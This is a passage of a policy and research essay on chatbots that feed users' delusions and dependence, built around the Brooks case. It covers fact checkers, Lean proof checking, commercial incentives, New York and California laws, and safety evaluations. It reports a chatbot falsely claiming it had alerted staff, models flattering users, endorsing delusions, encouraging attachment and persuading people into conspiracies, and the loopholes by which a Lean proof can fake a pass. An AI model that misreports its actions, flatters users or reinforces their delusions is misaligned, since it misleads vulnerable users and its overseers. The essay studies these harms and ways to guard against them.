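| Human expert | Complete, if the user doesn't choose the expert | Tens or hundreds of dollars | Days, or no answer at all | Dismisses an odd claim without reading it |

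A product could start with the cheap checkers and pay for an expert only when those checkers disagree or the stakes are high. If one user in a thousand needed a $100 review each week, a service with a million weekly users would spend $100,000 a week, or ten cents per user. A paid product can afford that, though perhaps a free one can't.

A web search is a more independent check than a second model, but only if the pages it finds have no connection to the user. Brooks listed himself on LinkedIn as an "independent cryptography researcher" because ChatGPT suggested it, so a careless search for experts who support Chronoarithmics could have found his own profile.

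### The accuracy of automated checkers

The best automated checkers are useful but make many mistakes. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, tested a checker from their company, Genstrata, on 29,320 claims that people had compared with a source document. It scored 79.5% on balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported claims it accepts and the share of unsupported claims it catches. The best rival on the public leaderboard also scored 79.5%, and guessing would score 50%.

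Two of the three models inside the checker, tested on their own, each accepted about 89% of the supported claims but caught only about 67% of the unsupported ones, a gap that the average hides. Suppose that 5% of the grand discoveries that reach such a model are real, and that it makes errors at the same rates. A rejection would then lower the chance that a discovery is real to below 1%, but an approval would raise it only to 12%. A product should therefore present a rejection as a serious warning and an approval as little more than a reason to keep checking. Presenting both as equally firm would further encourage a user like Brooks to write to the NSA about a false discovery.

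Checking claims in real conversations is harder than in this benchmark, which supplied the right document with each claim so the checker didn't have to search. *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers* (2026) cites 2025 research in which models with web search and explicit reasoning still struggled to verify political claims unless someone selected the evidence for them. Accuracy also depends on the subject. On ExpertQA, a set of questions from specialists in many fields, Genstrata's checker scored 60% and the leading rivals scored at most 61%. An amateur theory of physics is probably closer to those questions than to a news summary.

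Adding more models doesn't help much, at least on this benchmark. The Genstrata system combines models from three companies, yet it beat two of them by only about two points each and had no statistically significant lead over the third. Models from different companies are trained on much of the same text and can make the same mistakes. A disagreement between them is still a good reason to send the claim to a different kind of checker.

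### Can a chatbot talk people out of a false belief?

A correct fact check does little good if the user doesn't believe it. *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) provides the most encouraging evidence that users can be persuaded. In the study, 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory each described it and the evidence for it, and GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence in a short conversation. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted for at least two months.

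Follow-up studies in 2025 suggest that facts were the main reason the dialogues persuaded people. In one, by Costello and colleagues, the effect disappeared when the model had to persuade people without factual evidence. In another, Boissin and colleagues found that the dialogues worked about as well when people thought they were talking to a human expert. So a fact check should include reasons and address the user's own evidence, since a bare "false" would leave out what seems to persuade people.

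The same method can spread false beliefs. In *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o argue for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. A version without safety restrictions was as effective at raising belief in the theory as at lowering it, and the ordinary version gave similar results. Participants rated the chatbot more highly when it argued for the theory. Telling it to use only accurate information made it much less persuasive when arguing for the theory, and a corrective conversation afterwards undid the new beliefs.

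These participants held beliefs that many other people share, and none had a relationship with the chatbot that might give them a reason to defend it. Brooks believed in a discovery of his own, and he had been sleeping badly and talking all day to a chatbot that endorsed it. The 20% fall in participants' average confidence is a reason to try the same approach with people like him, but nobody should expect one conversation to be enough.

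### A proof of a famous theorem

Suppose a bus driver with no training in mathematics believes that he and a chatbot have proved Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two prime numbers (for example, 10 = 3 + 7). He asks the chatbot to draft an announcement, and the product starts a check.

The checker can't dismiss the driver's claim as implausible, because AI solved major open problems in 2026. A few years ago, it could have answered as Gemini did, since amateurs have sent mathematicians false proofs of famous theorems for centuries and chatbots were poor at original mathematics. The checker also can't assume that a problem is still open, because its training data may predate the solution. It should search for an existing proof first and then examine the driver's.

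Most such proofs are probably still wrong, partly because some models will try to prove whatever the user asks. *It agrees because you pushed back* describes BrokenMath, an October 2025 test of ten models in which even the best, GPT-5, tried to prove false statements 29% of the time. A second chatbot reading the driver's forty pages could make the same kind of mistake as the first.

A proof checker such as Lean can avoid this problem. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems write mathematics so precisely that a small program can verify every step. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how excited they are about it. If the driver's chatbot can translate the whole argument into Lean and the program accepts it, the argument proves the statement at the top of the file.

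Whether that statement is Goldbach's conjecture is a separate question. Compare these two:

```
∀ n : ℕ, 2 < n → Even n → ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p + q = n
∀ n : ℕ, 2 < n → Even n → ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime → p + q = n
```

The first line states the conjecture that every even number n above 2 is the sum of two primes. The second differs by one symbol, an arrow in place of the last "and", so it means that there are two numbers that add up to n *if* they are both prime. Anyone can prove this by choosing 4 and 4, because 4 isn't prime and so the two numbers don't have to add up to n. Lean would accept the proof, and the driver would see a message that his theorem had passed.

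The chatbot could also assume the conjecture as an axiom, or leave a gap marked with the word "sorry", which Lean accepts with only a warning. The product can guard against all of this:

- It runs Lean itself, on a clean installation, and doesn't rely on the chatbot's report of the result, which in Brooks's case was false.
- It lists every axiom that the proof uses, which Lean can do with one command. The list also exposes any gaps.
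- For a famous problem, it takes the formal statement from a collection that mathematicians have already checked, so that the driver and his chatbot supply only the proof.
- For a new theorem, it asks someone who knows both Lean and the subject to confirm that the formal statement says what the user thinks it says.

If the proof passes, the driver has a historic result and the check has helped him greatly. If it fails, the conjecture may still be true and some of his ideas may be sound, but he doesn't have a proof. The chatbot may then keep promising to fix the last gap, and formalising the proof may become his new obsession. The product should show plainly that the conjecture remains unproved and apply the session limit as usual.

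Chronoarithmics would probably have failed before Lean ran, because a theory in which numbers "emerge" over time has no precise statement to prove. The claim about encryption was much easier to test. The checker could encrypt a random sentence at full strength, keep the key and give Brooks's program the result. The program would pass only if it returned the original sentence, which the chatbot couldn't fake because it had never seen it. According to Milton, a cryptography expert did send Brooks some puzzles to crack with his theory, but then stopped responding. A product could run this kind of test in minutes, without depending on an expert to keep replying.

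### Love, missions and other claims without a test

No search or proof checker can establish whether a chatbot loves someone, or whether the universe has chosen a user for a mission. Labeling such claims "false" would overstate what is known and insult many religious people. But it is no better to say only that they "can't be tested", because the chatbot can easily reply that science has always missed such things.

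A fact check can still test specific claims connected to the mission. If the mission involves a prophecy, the product can record the predicted date and check afterward whether the event happened. If the chatbot claims to have chosen this user over everyone else, the operator can look up how often the same model tells other people that. The answer may hurt the user, so it should come from a person or in a carefully written message, and not during a crisis.

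Asking users questions about a belief is more suitable than telling them whether it is true. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"* (Hudon and Stip, 2025) suggests that chatbots use "reality-testing" nudges borrowed from cognitive behavioural therapy for psychosis. A therapist using this method keeps the patient's trust while asking questions that loosen a rigid belief, and may suggest small experiments to test it. A chatbot could ask what users would expect to see if a mission they believe in were not real. Hudon and Stip, both psychiatrists, have no trial to support the proposal. Because the chatbot asks the questions, this is also less of an outside check than the other methods.

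### What the chatbot can and can't do

Claims a chatbot makes about its own abilities are the easiest to check, because the operator already knows what it can do. For example, ChatGPT falsely told Brooks that it had sent their conversation for human review. Futurism reports that when he asked for proof, the chatbot described an internal alert it had supposedly triggered.

OpenAI could have caught this lie immediately. The operator knows which tools a chatbot has and keeps a log of when it uses them. If a chatbot writes that it has alerted staff, emailed a professor or run a program, the operator's software can look for the matching entry in the log. If there isn't one, the software can hold back the reply or add a correction underneath. This check requires no judgement about mathematics or the user's state of mind.

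The hard part is recognising the claim in the text. Raters checked some of the automatic flags for misrepresented abilities in the 19 users' chat logs, and most of those were wrong. A short list of specific claims should work better than a general search for exaggeration, and the first item should be the claim that the chatbot has sent a report to the company. A user who believes this false claim may stop looking for help. Brooks sent OpenAI a formal complaint anyway, but someone who trusted the chatbot more might have waited for a reviewer who didn't exist. The best correction would be a button that sends a real report.

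### After the verdict

The original chatbot can argue against even a good outside verdict. When Brooks's older brother told him to snap out of it, Brooks reported this to ChatGPT. It expressed sympathy, then explained under separate headings why his brother thought so and "Why you're not experiencing delusions of grandeur". It also offered to write a simpler version of the story for the brother. A product that pastes the verdict into the chat and lets the same model comment on it risks a similar response.

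It would be safer to show the verdict outside the conversation and clear the context before the chatbot discusses it. Later replies should then start from the verdict. Shapira and colleagues found that models were especially likely to follow an answer from a lookup tool, and usually sided with a trustworthy source when the user disagreed with it. The study used multiple-choice questions without two weeks of history, so a company would have to test whether the result holds in a long chat.

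Accurate evidence can also mislead. Chandra and colleagues used a model to show that a chatbot that reports only true facts can feed a false belief by choosing which ones to report. A citation under every sentence doesn't prevent this. The product could run two searches, one for the best case for a claim and one for the best case against it, and show the user both results even if the chatbot would have mentioned only one. It should also count sources that copy each other as one source, as Genstrata's system already does.

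Users may ignore the result, as Brooks ignored the fine print about mistakes. A warning about one particular claim, shown just before the user acts on it, is more likely to be heeded than a notice that never changes. But a checker that accepts 89% of supported claims wrongly rejects about one in nine, and Hobbs and Hinson warn that people learn to ignore a checker that makes such errors. This is another reason to check only a few consequential claims. The product could also withhold the draft email until the user opens the result. Adults could still write the email themselves, as they should be able to.

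Sending a claim to another company's model or to an expert reveals something about the user. The product can restate a claim about encryption without including the user's name or the rest of the conversation. Claims about a cheating husband or a rare illness are harder to anonymize, so the product should ask the user before sending them.

Keeping fact checks inside the company protects privacy better, but it also leaves the company to judge its own product. The company chooses the checker and which claims to check, and it can adjust both until almost no warnings appear. An auditor could take a random sample of consequential claims, including ones the product never checked, remove the personal details and send them to checkers the company didn't choose. The company would then have to publish how often its own check had missed a false claim.

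## Safeguards in products that profit from use

A company that runs its own fact checks can tune them until they rarely warn anyone, and it can weaken its other safeguards just as quietly. It decides how long a session may last and how many flags it takes to trigger a response, and it may lose money when a safeguard works. The conflict arises in four places:

- **Training.** Adjusting a model towards the replies that people rate highly rewards flattery.
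- **Targets.** A team with a goal for daily users has a reason to resist any change that might drive some of them away.
- **Tests.** In an A/B test, a company gives two versions of a product to two random groups of users and compares what they do. If it always keeps the version that brings more people back, it may end up with a flatterer that nobody set out to build.
- **Income.** An extra hour of chat can be worth a lot or nothing, depending on how the company charges.

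| Source of income | What an extra hour brings in | Safeguard most at risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flat subscription | Nothing directly, though attached users may be less likely to cancel | Making the chatbot less flattering |
| Advertising | More advertisements shown | Session limits |
| Charges for extra messages or features | More sales | Any limit that users can pay to exceed |
| Investors who reward growth | Little, as long as people return the next day | Anything that sends users to a rival |

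Many products combine several sources of revenue. ChatGPT has a free version and paid subscriptions, and OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would also test advertisements. Anthropic, which sells subscriptions to Claude, promised in February to keep it free of ads. Companion apps can also charge for intimacy, and people who rely on a companion to manage their mental health will probably pay. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that when Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal tendencies.

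### People prefer a chatbot that agrees with them

The best experimental evidence on this preference comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They asked 800 Americans to recall a real conflict with another person and discuss it with a chatbot for eight turns. Half got a model that endorsed their actions about as often as leading commercial models do, and the rest got one that disapproved.

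People who talked to the sycophantic model rated its replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to return to it with similar questions. They were also about 25% more convinced that they had been in the right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Two other experiments, in which 1,605 people read a reply to a written dilemma, gave similar results.

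Making the chatbot sound colder is unlikely to solve the problem. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied the style of the reply as well as its content, and a neutral, machine-like tone did not reduce sycophancy's effect on people's judgement. Participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest", so a company can't rely on its users to report flattery.

The experiments measured whether people said they would come back, not whether they did. They also had no neutral version, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from a dislike of criticism rather than a taste for flattery. OpenAI had better data on whether people came back, because it could observe how millions of people used its product.

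### OpenAI's choices in 2025

By April 2025, the share of people who returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure at OpenAI. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, report that engineers made many candidates for that month's update and narrowed them to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, users preferred the replies of one candidate, HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

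Before release, HH also had to go through a "vibe check" by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. The team thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. OpenAI released it anyway on 25 April. This was the flattering update that it withdrew within days. Staff traced the problem to training that had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

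OpenAI then went back to the March version, GG, which chief executive Sam Altman had also called too sycophantic. The company didn't want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Brooks asked ChatGPT about pi nine days after OpenAI decided to bring GG back, so he was probably using that version.

The company made ChatGPT safer afterwards. GPT-5, released in August, validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking, and outside experts agreed it was an improvement. But some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

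OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the newspaper that the company tracks return visits as a sign that people find ChatGPT useful. Most returning users probably do, but Brooks also came back every day, and a return rate doesn't distinguish people like him from the rest.

The account shows that a team at OpenAI noticed the problem before release, but the company gave more weight to a measure of use. It doesn't show that anyone there wanted to make users dependent.

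### When long sessions cost money

Companies also have a financial reason to want shorter sessions. Long conversations take a lot of computing power because the model processes the whole conversation again before each reply. Suppose every exchange adds 300 words. Over ten exchanges, the model processes 16,500 words. Over 100 exchanges, it processes about 1.5 million, or about 92 times as many. Companies can store and reuse some of this work, so their costs rise less steeply than the word count, but subscribers on a flat fee pay nothing extra to cover them. Clearing the context after a set number of messages could therefore both save the company money and protect the user.

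This reasoning doesn't always hold. The cap Brooks hit in his first week presumably existed to control costs, but it led him to buy a subscription. A company trying to grow may also accept losses on its heaviest users, as it does on free ones.

Harm can also cost companies money. OpenAI faced five wrongful death lawsuits by November 2025. Eight states sued it in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Public ridicule ended the HH update in two days, faster than any regulator could have acted.

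OpenAI has also worked on laws that would restrict it. In early 2026 it joined Common Sense Media in proposing a California ballot measure on children's use of chatbots, and SB 1119 built on that framework. Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, describes the company's role in negotiating the bill as a change in its approach to state rules. Critics objected to a company helping to write its own regulations. The advocacy group Children Now complained that the ballot measure had "numerous loopholes", and the sponsors dropped the measure. A company that expects regulation has good reasons to support a law it can accept, but such a law may still leave children better off than no law.

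### One cap, two verdicts

Whether a company keeps a safeguard after testing it can depend on what the company measures. Suppose a chatbot has a million weekly users, and the company tests a cap of two hours a day. The heaviest 5,000 users average four hours a day, or 28 a week, and the cap cuts this to 14. Everyone else averages three hours a week, and the cap reduces their use by only 1% because they seldom reach it.

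| Group | Users | Weekly hours before | Weekly hours after | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heaviest users | 5,000 | 140,000 | 70,000 | −50% |
| Everyone else | 995,000 | 2,985,000 | 2,955,150 | −1% |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 3,125,000 | 3,025,150 | −3.2% |

Average use has fallen by six minutes a week, or 3.2%, so the company would reject the cap if it rejects any change that lowers average use by more than 1%. But about 70% of the lost hours come from the heaviest 0.5% of users, so most of the drop the company counts as damage is the cap's intended effect.

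Suppose the company judges the cap by the hours of people who used the product for more than 25 hours a week before the test. Their use has halved, so the cap easily counts as a success. The company should compare them with equally heavy users who didn't get the cap, since some people cut down by themselves after an unusually busy week. It should also ask the capped users how they are doing, because some will be programmers who have lost working time and others will have moved to another app.

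The cap would barely change the count of daily users, because someone locked out after two hours has still used the product that day. Even if a fifth of the heaviest users left in annoyance, the company would lose 1,000 users out of a million. A target like OpenAI's 5% therefore discourages session limits less than it discourages making the model less flattering, which every user would notice.

### Who decides inside the company

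The choice of measure largely determines the result, so no one whose bonus depends on growth should make it. In a December 2025 letter, 42 state attorneys general asked AI companies to separate decisions about model safety from efforts to raise revenue. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they also asked companies to name the executives responsible for sycophantic and delusional replies and to tie staff performance measures to safety as well as growth. Four arrangements would help put this into practice.

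The first safeguard is a safety test that can block a launch. Model Behavior could object to HH but apparently couldn't stop it. OpenAI also had no finished test for sycophancy at the time, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Under a blocking rule, the company would set a maximum rate of flattery on a fixed set of conversations, including long ones, before anyone saw the A/B results. The maximum should be an absolute figure, because a rule that each update must be no worse than the last might have stopped HH but would have let OpenAI keep GG.

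A team outside the growth organisation should decide how long a session lasts, who counts as a high-risk user and how many flags trigger a response. Growth staff could propose changes to these thresholds but not make them. TikTok allegedly did the reverse when it planned to reconsider its time limit for teenagers if the limit cut their use too much.

Safe defaults matter because many people never open the settings. OpenAI now lets users choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "candid" or "friendly". An adult can reasonably choose the friendly one, but the company still has to set a default for everyone else. That default should be the version that does best on the safety tests, even if users return to another version more often.

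Finally, the company should keep a public record of changes. If it moved its break reminder from 90 minutes to three hours, the record would give the date, both figures, the reason and the expected effect on the heaviest users. For a classifier, the company could publish whether the threshold went up or down but withhold the number, so people can't word messages to score just below it. The attorneys general asked for public logs of incidents and corrections, which would include some of this information.

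A chief executive can overrule any internal team, and competition gives them a reason to. A public record wouldn't prevent that, but it would let journalists, courts and employees see when it happened.

### New York's ban on unsafe features

New York has gone further than most states in regulating the behaviour that brings children back. Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B on 28 October 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, which LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, calls a short turnaround for companies. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve kinds of "unsafe AI companion features" that operators may not provide to minors. Several of them concern attachment and engagement:

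- flattery or sycophancy;
- suggestions that the chatbot feels human emotions or has a personal relationship with the user;
- unprompted questions about the user's emotions;
- encouragement to keep the conversations secret or to withdraw from other people;
- output that optimises engagement in a way that overrides the product's safety guardrails.

The law covers general assistants as well as companion apps, with exceptions for tools restricted to purposes such as customer service or research. An operator has to check a user's age before providing any of the twelve features, so the default is a less flattering chatbot. An operator that doesn't check ages has to withhold the features from everyone in New York, including adults.

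The clause on engagement applies only when engagement overrides the product's own guardrails, so it does little to restrict a company with few guardrails. The ban on flattery doesn't have this problem, but it leaves a lot to interpretation. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection, told Levy that the law raises questions about "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

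Another clause could interfere with the safeguards described earlier. It bars a chatbot from using information about a minor's health, wellbeing or personal matters that it learned more than twelve hours before or in an earlier session. This would stop a companion from using old confidences to build intimacy. Read literally, it would also stop a product from remembering that a child mentioned suicide the day before, or from counting signs of dependence over a week. The New York State Senate text lacks the exception for safety information found in SB 1119. The state's attorney general can issue regulations under the law and could use them to clarify this.

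S9051B sets no session limit, so it complements California's approach, which also restricts engagement tricks. The version of SB 1119 that the Assembly Committee examined in July defined sycophancy as validation whose main purpose or effect is to optimise engagement. It barred chatbots from telling children that they need to return frequently, asking them for gifts or advertising products during a chat. The limits on gifts and advertising would give companies less reason to prolong a child's conversation.

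### Lobbying, cost and overlap

Companies rarely oppose child safety outright, so most of the argument is about which products a law covers. In *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, McQue (2026) reported for NPR that technology companies were trying to word state rules to exempt some of their key products. Exempting general assistants would be especially damaging, because Brooks was using one. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), an advocacy group, urged Hochul to sign S9051B as passed because it had been written by lawmakers, the attorney general and child advocates and, in the words of the group's director, Sacha Haworth, "not by the industry it regulates".

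Some of the industry's objections are reasonable. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo against an earlier version of the New York bill, pointed out that a ban on the word "I" would break almost every chatbot. It also objected to letting individuals sue for punitive damages. Neither provision is in the final text, but the memo's tutoring example still applies. A program that tells a pupil "I think you did a great job on that answer" might be offering a personal opinion, which the law forbids. The memo also called the engagement clause "vague and circular".

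The Business Council and TechNet both argue that legislators are adding new laws before anyone knows whether the old ones work. New York's previous law on AI companions had been in force for less than six months when the Council wrote its memo. In California, companies' first annual reports under SB 243 aren't due until July 2027. TechNet also counts three overlapping ways to bring a case over one conversation with a child. This overlap is a good reason to write one set of definitions and one crisis procedure, but a weaker reason to delay new laws, because a disclosure law can be in force for years without showing whether a ban on flattery would work.

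The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, says that yearly risk assessments and audits would burden small firms disproportionately. If an audit cost $200,000, a company with 10,000 users would pay $20 per user, while one with 100 million would pay a fifth of a cent. Legislators could scale the requirements to a company's size, but they shouldn't exempt small companies altogether, because a small companion app can have users who are very attached to it.

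A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the definition of sycophancy subjective and asked for bans on specific, identifiable conduct. Such bans would make some rules easier to enforce. An inspector can test in an afternoon whether an app pleads with people who say goodbye, but two inspectors may disagree about whether a compliment is excessive. However, a model trained to keep people talking may develop a tactic that isn't on the list of banned conduct.

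### Making harm expensive

Penalties and lawsuits change the incentive directly. New York's attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, as well as any profits from it and the destruction of algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data. A $20 monthly subscription brings in $240 a year, so one maximum penalty would equal a year's income from 104 subscribers. But if the state pursued only one violation in 10,000, the maximum penalty would average $2.50 per violation, and a company could treat it as a business expense. The law also doesn't specify whether violations are counted by message, conversation or child.

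Private lawsuits can cost far more. In the case over Sewell Setzer's death, a federal judge in Florida rejected Character.AI's argument that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output, and let the family sue over the app as a defective product. The parties later settled, so the court made no final ruling on what a safe design would have been.

Liability works best when the harm is a death or a hospital stay and there is a transcript of the conversations. Someone who gradually stops seeing friends over two years would find it hard to prove that a chatbot was responsible. Lawsuits may also discourage companies from looking for harm, since a detector that finds 1,350 dependent users a week creates a record that the company knew about them. A court or legislature could counter this by treating a failure to monitor as negligence and by giving companies credit for acting on what they find.

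### Would better training make limits unnecessary?

If a model has learned to flatter, stopping the conversation after an hour seems to leave the underlying problem in place. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, eight turns were enough to make people more certain that they were right, and no practical session limit would end a conversation that early. The researchers recommend training models for people's long-term good instead of their immediate satisfaction.

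One way to do this would be to ask users a week or a month after a conversation whether it had helped them, and to give those answers more weight in training than their first reactions. In May 2025, Brooks would presumably have given high marks to the replies that praised his theory, but by July he would have rated them very differently. Fewer people would reply, and updates would take longer. Someone who was still deluded after a month would still approve, so the company would need other evidence too.

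But training is subject to the same commercial pressure as session limits, and outsiders find it harder to check. OpenAI made its model less flattering in August 2025 and was worrying about the effect on users by October. The next update can undo such a change without outsiders noticing for weeks, while a parent would notice a missing one-hour limit the first evening. People can also still lose sleep by talking until four in the morning to an honest and well-behaved chatbot.

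## Testing whether the safeguards work

A parent can see that a one-hour limit exists, but not whether it helps a child. A company should first test a safeguard on old or simulated conversations, which costs little and puts nobody at risk. If the safeguard passes, the company can give it to a small, randomly chosen share of users, then to a larger share, and compare each group with the users who don't have it. After that, an independent auditor should periodically check that the safeguard still works as promised.

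Most published tests cover only the start of this sequence, and they judge the chatbot's replies, not the safeguards around them.

### Replaying real conversations

*DelusionEval*, the August 2026 test behind the earlier evidence on long contexts, draws on 18 users' transcripts. Brooks helped connect the researchers with participants. Moore and colleagues took 677 partly overlapping excerpts of about 19 messages each from the transcripts, choosing each because it showed one of 16 chatbot behaviours.

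After the judge model scores a reply, the test discards that reply and goes back to the original transcript, so a bad reply never influences the rest of the conversation. The table shows how often some of the models produced three of the behaviours.

| Model | Endorses a delusion | Expresses romantic interest | Discourages self-harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 21.1% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0% | 10.7% | 5.7% |
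| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 31.1% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 59.2% | 37.4% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 50.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8% | 58.2% | 25.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 71.9% | 37.4% |
| Replies in the original transcripts | 85.4% | 90.8% | 28.0% |

These rates come from deliberately difficult conversations, so they would be much lower in ordinary use. A single safety score would be misleading, because Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, seldom endorsed a delusion but hardly ever discouraged self-harm. Newer models weren't reliably better. GPT-4o produced more delusional replies than the older GPT-4 Turbo, and the rate fell only with GPT-5.4.

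One pass through the test cost between $34 and $228 per model, including the judge, so even a small company could afford to run it before every update. But outsiders can't repeat the part that matters most for session limits, because Moore and colleagues couldn't reliably remove personal details from the long conversation histories and kept them private.

GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies, yet it behaved much better in the researchers' replay. Some improvement was inevitable because they had chosen moments when the original chatbot behaved badly. But they suspect the replay also went better because it lacked ChatGPT's hidden instructions and memory. If so, testing the model without them makes ChatGPT look safer than it is.

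### Simulating a user who grows attached

Unlike a replayed user, a simulated user can react to the new reply. In *CoMPASS*, Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) used a simulated user to test how chatbots respond to a growing parasocial bond, a one-sided attachment like a fan's to a television presenter. Claude Sonnet 4 played four characters, including a recently widowed retiree who opens with small talk.

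In conversations of up to 12 turns, the character treated the chatbot more and more as a person, expressed growing affection, handed decisions over to it, did all three, or did none. The researchers ran each combination five times with eight models, for a total of 800 conversations. A judge model scored each reply from 0 (keeps a boundary) to 3 (actively encourages the bond).

| Model | Average score | Change in attachment score per turn when the user did all three |
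| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.14 | −0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.26 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.39 | +0.04 |
| GPT-5 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.80 | +0.15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 | +0.31 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.82 | +0.32 |
| Grok Fast (older version) | 0.99 | +0.23 |

Models from the same company got similar scores regardless of size, which suggests that training choices matter more than size does. A second judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, ranked the eight models in almost the same order as the first judge, Claude Sonnet 4. This makes it less likely that the Claude models scored best because a Claude model was judging them.

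The judges agreed on how the models ranked but disagreed on most other results. Claude gave 52% of replies a score of 0, while GPT-5.2 gave only 9% that score. The worst model's score was 7.1 times the best model's according to Claude, and 2.4 times according to GPT-5.2. In 10 of 24 planned comparisons, they disagreed on whether the user's escalation had made the replies significantly worse.

This is a problem for any rule that blocks a launch above a fixed score. With a pass mark of 0.5, four of the models would pass with Claude as the judge. GPT-5.2's scores averaged 0.49 to 0.80 points higher, so perhaps none would pass with GPT-5.2 as the judge. A company therefore has to specify the judge along with the pass mark, and compare the judge's scores with those of human raters. Singh and colleagues haven't yet made that comparison.

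Twelve turns may also be too few. In a 36-turn pilot conversation, the older Grok model ended up calling the user "my beloved" and supporting a decision to live entirely for the chatbot.

### Testing the app people use

Researchers usually test a model through its API (application programming interface), the connection programmers use to send messages to it directly. Most people use an app, which may add its own instructions and filters. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, April 2026) checked whether this makes a difference.

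The conversations were unscripted. Another model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user, starting from one of 14 messages about conspiracies, signs of mania or odd theories. For the app tests, research assistants pasted its messages into ChatGPT by hand. Testing each opening message on two models, with two ways of reaching each model, produced 56 conversations of 20 turns each. The research assistants marked each instance of eight behaviours and rated its strength from 1 to 3. The table gives the average total per turn.

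| | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, app | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, app |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All harmful behaviours | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Reinforcing a delusion | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Flattery | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| All protective behaviours | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Referring the user to help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

GPT-4o looked 6.5 times as harmful as GPT-5 through the API but was 3.3 times as harmful in the app, so an API test would have exaggerated the improvement for ordinary users. In the app, the two models referred users to help about equally often, but GPT-4o did so mostly near the start of conversations and GPT-5 mostly near the end, when a user in a spiral needs it more.

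Kirgis and colleagues also compared their October 2025 API results for GPT-5 with another tester's August results from the same starting messages. In August, harmful behaviours had outweighed protective ones by about ten to one. By October, the protective ones were well ahead, although the model's name in the API hadn't changed. A later change could as easily make the model worse, so testers should date their results and companies should repeat the tests after every update.

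### What the tests leave out

Dependence and delusions can take weeks to develop, but all three tests use short conversations, apart from *DelusionEval*'s extra runs with longer histories. None of the tests includes memory from earlier conversations. Kirgis and colleagues used ChatGPT's temporary chats to keep one conversation from affecting the next, and they list the lack of memory as a limitation.

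The simulated users are also poor stand-ins for people in tests of whether a safeguard helps. Singh and colleagues told theirs never to have a moment of insight, and Kimi K2 was instructed not to end the conversation. A break reminder can't work on a user with those instructions. One simulated user in the ChatGPT tests eventually agreed to call a crisis line, then kept chatting as it reported riding in an ambulance and arriving at the hospital.

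The biggest gap in testing is that most tests don't include the safeguards themselves. A bare model has no timer, escalation trigger or outside fact check. Even in the app, a 20-turn conversation might end before a break reminder appears. Companies could address this by providing test accounts with an adjustable clock. A tester could then jump ahead two hours, see whether the cap locks the chat, and try to get round it by starting a new one. The tester could also check what happens when a user sends a suicidal message just before the cap, such as at minute 59 of a one-hour limit.

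OpenAI's *Update on mental health related work* describes new evaluations that simulate extended conversations about mental health, which should help test safeguards in long chats. Most of the company's published results still concern the chatbot's replies. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that replies falling short of its standards had dropped by 65% to 80%. That improvement is worthwhile, but it doesn't show whether any users slept better or gave up a false belief.

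### Designing a field trial

Only a trial with real users can answer those questions. For example, a company could randomly divide adult users' accounts into four groups. One gets a two-hour daily cap, one has the context cleared after each session, one gets both and one gets neither. The results would help settle whether long hours or long contexts do more harm, which the existing research can't.

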